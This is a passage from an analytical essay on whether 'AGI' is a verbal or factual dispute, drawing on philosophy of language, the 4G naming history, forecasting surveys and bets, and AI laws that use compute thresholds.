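Most disputes are harder to sort out, because people often can't say exactly what they mean by a word. Chalmers offers a test that doesn't depend on definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a claim that both sides can state without the word, that they still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a claim, the dispute is at least partly about something other than words. If there isn't, it is almost certainly verbal.

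A claim is part of the original dispute if settling it, either way, would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question. Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can still disagree about whether he used the knife when the word "murderer" is banned. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to discuss once "planet" is banned. Banning the word can fail as a test for very basic words such as "good", which are hard to replace with anything simpler, but "AGI" isn't one of them.

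Whether the dispute is about words or facts depends on who is arguing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas could accept every score that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 and still call it AGI. Their dispute is about words, because his definition of AGI requires only generality and theirs requires full marks. But if two managers both use the definition in OpenAI's Charter and disagree about whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work, their dispute is about facts.

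It is harder to tell whether Greg Brockman and his critics disagree about words or facts. Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This could be tested by giving the same tasks to eight-year-olds and Astra. But Brockman calls AGI a fuzzy concept and might accept Walsh's claim, in which case they don't disagree about it. Rebecca Johnson's main reason for not calling Astra AGI is that the term has no stable definition, which wouldn't matter if people stopped using the term. Her other objection, that a high score on a benchmark doesn't establish much beyond that benchmark, would still apply.

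The table applies the test to a typical supporter and a typical critic of the claim that Astra is AGI.

| Question | With the word banned | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 enough for AGI? | Disappears, since both accept the score | – |
| Must AGI match the median adult or the best one? | Disappears | – |
| Has the AGI era begun? | Leaves only a guess about what historians will say | Waiting |
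| How often does Astra make serious mistakes in ordinary work? | Survives | Giving it the same kind of job many times and counting the errors |
| Can Astra learn over months, as a new employee does? | Survives | Comparing its work in the first and sixth months of one job |
| Can Astra do whole jobs? | Survives | Comparing it with people who do the entire job, including what nobody asked them to do |
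| Does Astra's success at small games carry over to open-ended problems? | Survives | Testing it on problems without fixed rules or clear goals |

Arguments about reliability can easily confuse questions about words with questions about facts. A supporter can quote Huxiu's figure of 12 hours of independent work at a 50 percent success rate, a critic can quote the 70 minutes at 80 percent, and both can be right. They disagree only about how reliable AGI has to be, which is a question of definition. But neither figure measures how well Astra would do a particular job. OpenAI has said that Astra can draft a tax return from an employee's wage statement, and Axios cautioned that nobody yet knew how well it would handle such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors. An accounting firm could have Astra draft a thousand returns and count how many an accountant has to correct, and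 the result would not depend on how anyone defines "AGI".

Some people who argue about AGI are interested in different questions. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish human-level intelligence, which performs as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which works by similar processes. A machine could have either without the other. They suggest that rival definitions may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word". They also ask how much of a model's score comes from ability and how much from having met similar material in training, a factual question that would remain even if people stopped using the word "AGI".

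In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) rates Astra as "Proto-AGI". But he argues that the label may not matter much for education, because a system can undermine the assumptions behind homework and exams long before it meets every philosopher's definition of AGI.

### Why more evidence may not settle the verbal part

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, it seems people should just declare it over. Chalmers points out that this isn't always possible, because some words have consequences. Whether an act counts as "torture" affects how people judge it, and the meaning of a word in a contract can decide who owes money. "AGI" has been both a word that affects people's judgments and a contract term that can decide who owes money.

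The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of words that people will probably always argue about. He called them "essentially contested concepts" in a 1956 paper, and democracy was one of his examples. Everyone praises democracy, but some people care most about elections and others about equality or taking part in decisions. Gallie set seven conditions, and AGI meets most of them:

| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
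|---|---|
| The word credits something with an achievement | Yes; even people who fear AGI think building it would be a feat |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as breadth, reliability and learning |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes; OpenAI's Charter puts paid work first and Chollet puts learning first |
| The meaning can change with circumstances | Yes; most researchers dropped physical work when robotics fell behind |
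| Users know that others contest their use | Mostly, though Gary Marcus considers the meaning reasonably clear |
| All users accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses helps to develop what was good in the example | Partly; rival researchers have built better tests, but rival advertisers haven't |

The main difficulty is the original example, because no machine exists that everyone accepts as AGI. The human mind could serve instead, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that even people have general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* doesn't settle whether this condition is met. It argues only that more evidence about what machines can do won't necessarily end the disagreement. For example, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, people largely agreed on what the model had done but argued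 about whether it counted as general intelligence.

Unlike the dispute over democracy, the dispute over AGI would mostly end if someone built a machine that could do everything people can do, as reliably and for as long, because that machine would satisfy almost every definition. Nobody argues over whether a pocket calculator is AGI, because it satisfies none of them. The meaning of "AGI" is hard to agree on mainly for systems between these two, such as Astra.

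### Replacing one vague word with several precise ones

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who thought that many philosophical disputes were verbal, proposed a method he called explication, which replaces a vague everyday word with a more exact one for a particular purpose. The new term should stay fairly close in meaning to the old one, but usefulness matters more than a perfect match. Carnap's example was "fish", which people once used for whales too. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because animals with gills and cold blood have much more in common with each other than with whales. The narrator of *Moby Dick*, whom Chalmers quotes, knows that whales have lungs and warm blood but still calls them fish. He has the same facts about whales as the zoologists but uses the word for a different purpose.

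An explication is good or bad for a purpose, so several precise terms can replace "AGI" without any of them being the true one:

- A labour ministry needs to know what share of paid tasks a system can do acceptably for less than a worker's wage.
- A safety regulator needs to know what harm a system could do without human help, even if it is useless in an office.
- A researcher studying intelligence may want to know how much experience a system needs before it can do something new.

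OpenAI's Charter roughly serves the first purpose and Chollet's formula the third. They conflict only when both are called "AGI". That is a good reason to give each replacement its own name, as Subasioglu and Subasioglu do. They propose "True Intelligence" and openly stipulate its meaning. To qualify, a system would have to combine information from several senses and reorganise what it knows, among other things, so a machine could outperform every accountant and still fail. This definition may help researchers decide what to build, but it would not help the labour ministry. They also admit that "true" implies that other systems are not really intelligent.

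### Who are the experts?

Most people who say "AGI" couldn't test a machine for it, but that alone doesn't make the word meaningless. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that language involves a "division of linguistic labour", in which ordinary speakers rely on experts to identify what a word refers to. A man who buys a gold ring can't tell gold from a good imitation, but by "gold" he means the metal that experts can identify. This works for gold because the experts agree on what gold is, and a jeweller who sells brass as gold is wrong by a standard the jeweller also accepts.

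People who want to defer to an expert on AGI can choose between companies that sell AI systems and organizations that test them. OpenAI knows more about Astra than anyone else, but it profits if people think Astra is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares such a company to one that writes the safety standard for its own products. The standard may be sound, but the public has reason to doubt it. The ARC Prize Foundation is more independent, and it tests systems it didn't build. But it is an authority only on how well Astra learns small games, and it doesn't claim to certify AGI.

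Brockman didn't quite accept the role of expert either. He left users to decide whether Astra was AGI, though they were presumably hoping OpenAI could tell them.

In a variation on the squirrel story, Chalmers supposes that both speakers use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it. One of them is then mistaken, and a dictionary or a survey could show which. Deferring to the community can't settle the meaning of "AGI" this way, because the community hasn't agreed on one.

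### What happened to "4G"

Even a recognised authority can lose control of what a term means. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets standards for mobile networks. In 2002 it began planning the fourth generation, or 4G, under the official name IMT-Advanced. *Requirements related to technical performance for IMT-Advanced radio interface(s)* (2008) required a network to be able to send a phone 15 bits per second per hertz of radio spectrum in ideal conditions, or 600 megabits per second on a 40-megahertz channel. Small packets of data had to cross an empty network in less than 10 milliseconds, and connections had to work on trains travelling at 350 kilometres an hour. The report also mentioned speeds of 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second, but only as "targets for research".

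Developers submitted six proposals in October 2009, and independent groups around the world helped evaluate them. On October 21, 2010, ITU (2010) announced that the proposals had merged into two technologies, LTE-Advanced and WirelessMAN-Advanced, and that both met every requirement. It called them "true 4G technologies".

American phone companies were already using the name 4G for other technologies. Sprint had spent two years promoting a 4G service that used WiMAX, an earlier technology, and Verizon was about to launch a network based on LTE, the forerunner of LTE-Advanced. In early November, T-Mobile began advertising "America's Largest 4G Network". According to Associated Press' *T-Mobile renames upgraded 3G network '4G'* (2010), that network used HSPA+, an improved form of 3G that its users in Sweden knew as "Turbo 3G". T-Mobile's spokesman argued that nine out of ten customers would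 say 4G was about speed, and that its downloads were as fast as its rivals'. Sprint answered that 4G was about the underlying technology, and one of its executives mocked T-Mobile's claim in Fierce Network's *Battle erupts over T-Mobile's largest 4G network claims*.

By ITU's rule, none of these networks was 4G, so Sprint and Verizon were poorly placed to complain. Less than seven weeks after the October announcement, ITU (2010) accepted in a press release about a radio regulation seminar that the term 4G, "while undefined", could also apply to LTE, to WiMAX and to 3G networks that performed substantially better than the first ones. ABI Research noticed the passage four days later in *The ITU Indirectly Admits That Its Use of "4G" Was Wrong* (2010). AT&T, which had earlier criticized T-Mobile for misleading 4G marketing, renamed its own HSPA+ network "4G" in January 2011, as ABI Research's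 *G Whiz* (2011) reported.

ITU stopped reserving the term "4G" for technologies that met its technical standard, but it kept the standard. RCR Wireless News' *LTE-Advanced and WirelessMAN-Advanced comprise 4G requirements* (2012) says that ITU changed its requirements so that carriers could use the label. That is a little misleading, because the official IMT-Advanced designation still went only to the two technologies that had passed. Engineers could still use the official name, while advertisers used "4G" more or less as they liked.

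The quarrel between T-Mobile and Sprint was almost entirely about what "4G" meant. They could have agreed on how fast each network was and what technology it used without using the term. The dispute over AGI is also about facts, because even without the term, people would disagree about how well Astra would do a whole job.

No recognised standards body has set requirements for AGI, as ITU did for IMT-Advanced, or invited developers to submit systems for assessment. AGI also has no separate technical name that people could use if advertisers took over the popular one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the ARC Prize Foundation can each decide only what their own definitions mean. A new standards body would help, but ITU's experience suggests that keeping a test strict would be easier than stopping companies from using the name.

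Advertising regulators sometimes handle such disputes better. In 2020 T-Mobile challenged AT&T's use of "5G Evolution" for a network that was technically 4G. An industry review board sided with T-Mobile, and AT&T agreed to stop (Gately, 2020, *AT&T to End '5G Evolution' Ads After WatchDog Group's Order*). A similar board could ask a company what evidence it has for advertising a model as AGI, but it would first have to work out what customers take the term to mean.

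### Drop the word, fix it or qualify it?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, thinks people should stop using the term "AGI". She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single thing from far away. In the early 2000s, when every AI system was narrow, the term was useful for pointing in a general direction. Today's best systems are inside the cloud. They meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, because AI is very good at some things and bad at others that people find equally easy. One person may now use "AGI" for a 2025 model with access to tools, another for a machine that could run civilisation by itself, and a third for a copy of the human brain.

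Toner suggests that people who expect a sudden change in the world should name whatever they think will cause it. Her examples include AI that can do all AI research without people, and self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips. Both are much easier to check for than AGI. Some of her other suggestions are less clear, such as "AI that is as adaptable as humans", which raises the old question of which humans, and conscious AI, for which there is no agreed test. For AI far beyond today's, she recommends "superintelligence", which she admits is also vague but thinks is still far enough away to be useful. If she is right about AGI, "superintelligence" will have the same problem as AI gets closer to it.

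Others would drop the term because users learn so little from it. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that he doesn't think it matters whether models are generally intelligent. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know what it does well and what each task costs.

Writers can follow Toner's proposal to stop relying on the word "AGI" even though it is well established, because they don't have to wait for anyone else to stop. An engineer could likewise write "IMT-Advanced" while the billboards said "4G". The word "AGI" is in OpenAI's mission, the name of the best-known benchmark and the title of an academic journal, but none of its meanings is well established. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls the term "indispensable to current discourse" but unfit for settling claims. Toner also accepts that it won't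 disappear overnight.

A single definition for everybody would shorten arguments, but someone would have to choose it. The labour ministry and the safety regulator would want different definitions, and companies would lobby for a threshold that suited them. Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test, because general intelligence covers so much. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* more realistically proposes "definitional sovereignty", in which public institutions could challenge, certify and revise the definitions they get from companies and researchers. A government could then adopt a threshold for its own purposes without persuading the rest of the world. Public institutions would need staff who can test AI systems, and a company could still use a different definition in its advertising.

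The third remedy is to keep the word but always say which definition it refers to. In Chalmers's version, philosophers replace "freedom" with "freedom₁" and "freedom₂" and see whether they still disagree. Similarly, someone can say that Astra is AGI by Agüera y Arcas's definition, but nobody has shown it to be AGI by the Charter's. Brockman and Walsh could probably both accept that statement. They could then discuss which definition describes something that matters, and why.

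This remedy is easy to apply, since even a single journalist can ask "By which definition?" But qualifications tend to get lost. T-Mobile originally said that its network offered "4G speeds", which was defensible, and then shortened this to "4G". A company can also look at a model's results first and then choose a definition that the model meets. To prevent that, the company would have to publish its definition before testing the model and say what result would count as failure.

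Naming a definition also doesn't help much if the definition is vague. Two people who both cite the Charter may still mean different things by "most economically valuable work". They can ban that phrase too, and would then have to say which jobs they mean and how many mistakes they would tolerate. For a claim about one machine, it is usually quicker to start with those details and leave "AGI" out.

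## What happens to forecasts, bets and laws that depend on the word?

It's easy to describe one machine without using the term "AGI", but forecasters, bettors and legislators often need the term to name the event they want to predict, bet on or regulate. They have to define it with a question that somebody can answer, and a small change in the wording can shift the answer by decades.

### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

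In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 and a 10 percent chance by 2027. They also asked about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer to that question was 2116.

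An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If a machine can examine patients, choose treatments, operate and comfort relatives better than people can, it can do a surgeon's job. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but it is 69 years later. Perhaps "task" made respondents think of something like an exam question, while "occupation" reminded them of everything else a job involves. A journalist who reports that experts expect AGI in 2047 could have reported 2116 from the same survey.

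In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the gap differently, writing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would make the later date reasonable, but the survey told people to consider feasibility, not adoption. The review also defines high-level machine intelligence in two ways, first as outperforming humans at every task and later as carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical person. The second definition comes from an older survey and is much easier to meet.

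Both medians had moved earlier since the 2022 survey, one from 2060 to 2047 and the other from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues trust the shift toward earlier dates more than the specific dates, because rephrasing a question about the same milestone can change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

No larger survey had replaced this one by early 2026, but in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of experts repeatedly. The median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century". The panel disagreed much more about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. About a year later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. The experts can still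 disagree about how much of the credit belongs to Claude, but the question is clear.

Some forecasts of AGI differ because they are about different events. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use. Three are about work: doing most economically valuable work, doing most professions as well as a typical person, or matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other five require AI to have the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, pursue complex goals independently, automate AI research, automate science in general, or affect society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

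The review separates the first existence of a capability from its wide use and from its measurable effects on society, which could come long after the other two. American factories, for example, became much more productive as a sector only two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Many disagreements would remain even with a shared definition, according to the review, because people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

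### A car kit and an Atari game

Forecasting sites can't wait for people to agree on a definition of AGI, so they write criteria for settling each question. On Metaculus, Anthony (2020) asked *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to Metaculus (2023), a single system has to pass several tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. A harder question leaves out "weakly" and includes tests that only some people can complete. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of that harder question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, uses the same criteria.

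The verdicts below are estimates, not rulings by Metaculus:

| Question | What the system has to do | Has AI done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Probably could, but the contest no longer runs |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on sentences where common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Almost certainly |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, from images, after training on fewer than ten such exams | The score, yes; the training limit is hard to check |
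| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Needs a demonstration under these rules |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it | Needs a demonstration |
| General | Assemble a detailed model car from the instructions, using robotic hands | Probably not |
| General | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | Probably |
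| General | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably |

In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the weaker question was 2026. By October it had moved to October 17, 2027, even though models had improved. The question's criteria may explain the later date. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, one trader bet against it because the criteria include the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and require one system to do everything. AI companies have little commercial reason to test a model on that game under these exact conditions.

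The median Metaculus forecast for AGI, rather than "weakly" general AI, fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues warn that precise criteria tend to make such forecasts earlier, because they replace a broad idea with a narrower one that is usually easier to achieve.

A system could meet every criterion in Metaculus's question without persuading anyone that it was AGI. It might assemble the car and pass the exams but be unable to learn a new job, which isn't one of the criteria. Manifold has a small market on this possibility, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*. When Metaculus settles its question, the market's creator will decide whether the system that met the criteria deserves to be called AGI. Traders put the chance that it won't at 76 percent. A model that most people call AGI might also leave the Metaculus question open because it has no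 robot body to assemble the car with.

Gamblers use the word "rulescuck", which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* defines as someone who predicts an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality in its rules. Vaguer rules aren't much safer for bettors. The market on whether weak AGI would arrive by the end of 2025 required industry experts to agree that it had, and one user refused to bet because they considered such experts biased.

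Forecasts about measurable things are easier to learn from than a forecast such as "AGI by 2025". Because François Chollet's forecast was about a specific test, ARC-AGI-3, he could tell that it was too slow by about a factor of two. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

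### Gary Marcus's bets

In 2022, Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He called the term "pretty vague" and replaced it with five tasks:

1. Watch a movie and say accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
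4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from instructions in ordinary language.
5. Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks in 2029. Marcus later clarified that one system had to do all three. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) raised the stake, but Musk had not replied a week after the first offer. The bet may have been a good one for him. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96 percent chance that AI would manage more than two of the tasks before 2030.

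Musk later predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against that too in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk's date passed without such a system.

Marcus did find an opponent for a third bet, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had just left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, drop cooking because it depends on robotics and list ten tasks:

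| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new movie; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert proofs for computer checking |

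If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. On the money alone, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 91 percent chance of winning. Forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17 percent chance in January 2025.

The bettors tried to prevent either side from losing on a technicality. AI doesn't have to have done a task already, as long as the judges think it could with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The bettors allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten separate systems. Both must accept the judges, who can take months to decide. After a mathematician raised concerns about the last task, the bettors specified that the AI has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

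One reader objected that writing prize-winning books and screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries would show much more than AGI, and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. Another thought the books and screenplays might be feasible. But the scoring favours Marcus, as the first reader suggested. A system that fails at all three can succeed at only seven tasks, so Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one thing that almost no human can do. He would lose if a machine only matched a good lawyer, a good programmer and an ordinary moviegoer, even though it might well meet Marcus's own definition of AGI.

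The bettors agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They didn't say that fewer would be evidence against it, so a win for Marcus won't by itself show that AGI doesn't exist.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus, who is a party to the bet, counted at most four successes on its ten tasks by any system in 2025, and possibly none. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after that remark. The judges may have to decide whether the proof was "paradigm-shifting", whether "Nobel-caliber" covers mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, and how much Alpöge contributed.

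Other bettors avoid such judgements almost entirely. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made a bet about how soon AGI would come that could be settled without defining the term. They listed milestones that included exact scores on mathematics and programming tests, a robot that can load and unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. They would win if no more than one milestone was reached by the end of 2025. By February 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8 percent chance.

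Investors also bet on AI without defining AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies want to borrow more to build, so lenders can charge more. But interest rates measure only what investors expect. They could stay low because investors are wrong, or because AGI exists but changes the economy slowly.

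### Laws that name AGI and laws that count

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, which must study technologies that could lead to AGI and report to Congress. Not much in the act depends on what AGI means. The committee can start work without settling the definition, and no company gains or loses rights when AGI arrives, unlike under the old AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft.

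The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as, roughly, AI that can work by itself for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Many people would call a machine that only matches people AGI, so the bill's definition may be met sooner than the word "superintelligence" suggests. But the bill's main requirement, government testing before release, applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer can't avoid the test by arguing that its model isn't superintelligent.

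The European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California law on frontier AI also classify models by the number of operations used to train them. The EU's law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and large developers of models above it must publish their safety plans.

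Developers can work out in advance whether they will cross such a line. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second will reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Nobody has to decide whether the resulting model is intelligent. Sarma and colleagues consider these thresholds attractive for that reason, but crude. The same amount of computation can produce a strong model or a weak one, developers may stop just below the line, and outsiders often can't verify the numbers.

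A third kind of rule depends on what a system can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies that require extra precautions when a model gains certain dangerous abilities, such as in cyberattacks or biology. Sarma and colleagues propose similar triggers for government plans, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. These triggers are harder to measure than computation but closer to what governments worry about. A system could help to make a weapon long before it met any definition of AGI, so a safety law that applied only to AGI could take effect too late.

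A rule's purpose should also affect how cautious its threshold is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that some false alarms are reasonable under a definition meant to trigger protection early, but not under one that decides a public verdict. A government might sensibly require safety tests for a model that has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, but the same evidence wouldn't justify announcing that AGI exists.

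### Who writes the definition, and who can change it?

Even a precise threshold can favour whoever controls it. The DAF-AGI audit in Aguilera Briones's paper therefore covers who writes, certifies and revises a definition, who gains from the verdict, and whether outsiders can verify or appeal a decision. People can use the results to decide how much independent checking they want.

The first two rows below draw mainly on the paper's own audit, and the others apply its questions to a bet and a law:

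| Rule | Who wrote it | Who gains from a verdict | Who certifies it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | OpenAI, if people believe it has succeeded | OpenAI | OpenAI, by an undisclosed procedure |
| ARC-AGI | Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation | Companies with high scores; the foundation, if AI still fails | The foundation | The foundation, in numbered public versions |
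| The 2027 bet | Marcus and Brundage | The winner, mostly in reputation | Judges whom both accept | Both bettors together |
| The EU's training threshold | EU legislators | Developers who stay below it | The Commission, after developers notify it | The Commission |

The EU's rule also lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk. OpenAI offers no comparable procedure for disputing a claim that it has met its Charter's definition.

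Aguilera Briones worries most about countries that adopt definitions from elsewhere. The 19 countries in a Latin American AI index produce about 6.6 percent of the world's economic output but receive only about 1.12 percent of its investment in AI. They are unlikely to write the benchmarks that everyone uses. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that such a country can still become a "contesting taker", which uses a foreign definition but employs people who can test it, object to it and refuse later changes. This costs much less than building a rival AI industry.

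The paper applies the audit to its own proposal too. Aguilera Briones discloses that governments' adoption of these ideas would benefit the author professionally.

### Rewriting "AGI has arrived"

After the launch of Astra, Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. This is a good claim to practise on because he did not define the term. It was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

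Claims with an exact answer are the easiest to check. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of earlier predictions, could confirm at once that AI had solved the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, because several systems got perfect scores. Judging another prediction, about AI writing a text adventure as good as one of the reviewer's favourites, depends on taste. Most paid work falls between these two, so checking a claim about it requires human judges and rules for them to follow.

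Suppose Huang meant that Astra outperforms people at most paid desk work. A version of his claim that someone could check might specify:

1. The system is GPT-6 Astra as customers can buy it on March 1, 2027, including its memory features and tools. Nobody may adapt it to the test.
2. An independent group draws 50 desk occupations at random, so that an occupation with twice the total wages is twice as likely to be in the sample. It collects 20 new projects from each, and each project would take an experienced worker about a week.
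3. Astra and workers with at least five years' experience do the same projects with the same instructions and files.
4. Employers compare the results without knowing who produced them. Astra wins an occupation if they prefer its work on more than half of the projects and find no more serious errors in it than in the workers' results.
5. The claim passes if Astra wins at least 32 of the 50 occupations.

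A majority of 26 out of 50 could easily be luck. If Astra were really better in occupations that pay exactly half of all desk wages, it would win about 25 on average, and 32 or more only about 3 percent of the time.

The test would need about 1,000 weeks of human work, or 20 years for one person. Nvidia or OpenAI could pay for it, but neither should choose the occupations or the judges. The organisers would publish the rules before the first project and apply any later changes only to future tests.

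The rewritten claim leaves out plumbing and nursing, so passing wouldn't show that Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. It also doesn't cover whether Astra could learn a job over several months. Someone who thinks AGI requires either could accept the result and ask for another test. If Astra won only 20 occupations, Huang could still say AGI had arrived in some other sense, but he would have to give up the claim about desk work.
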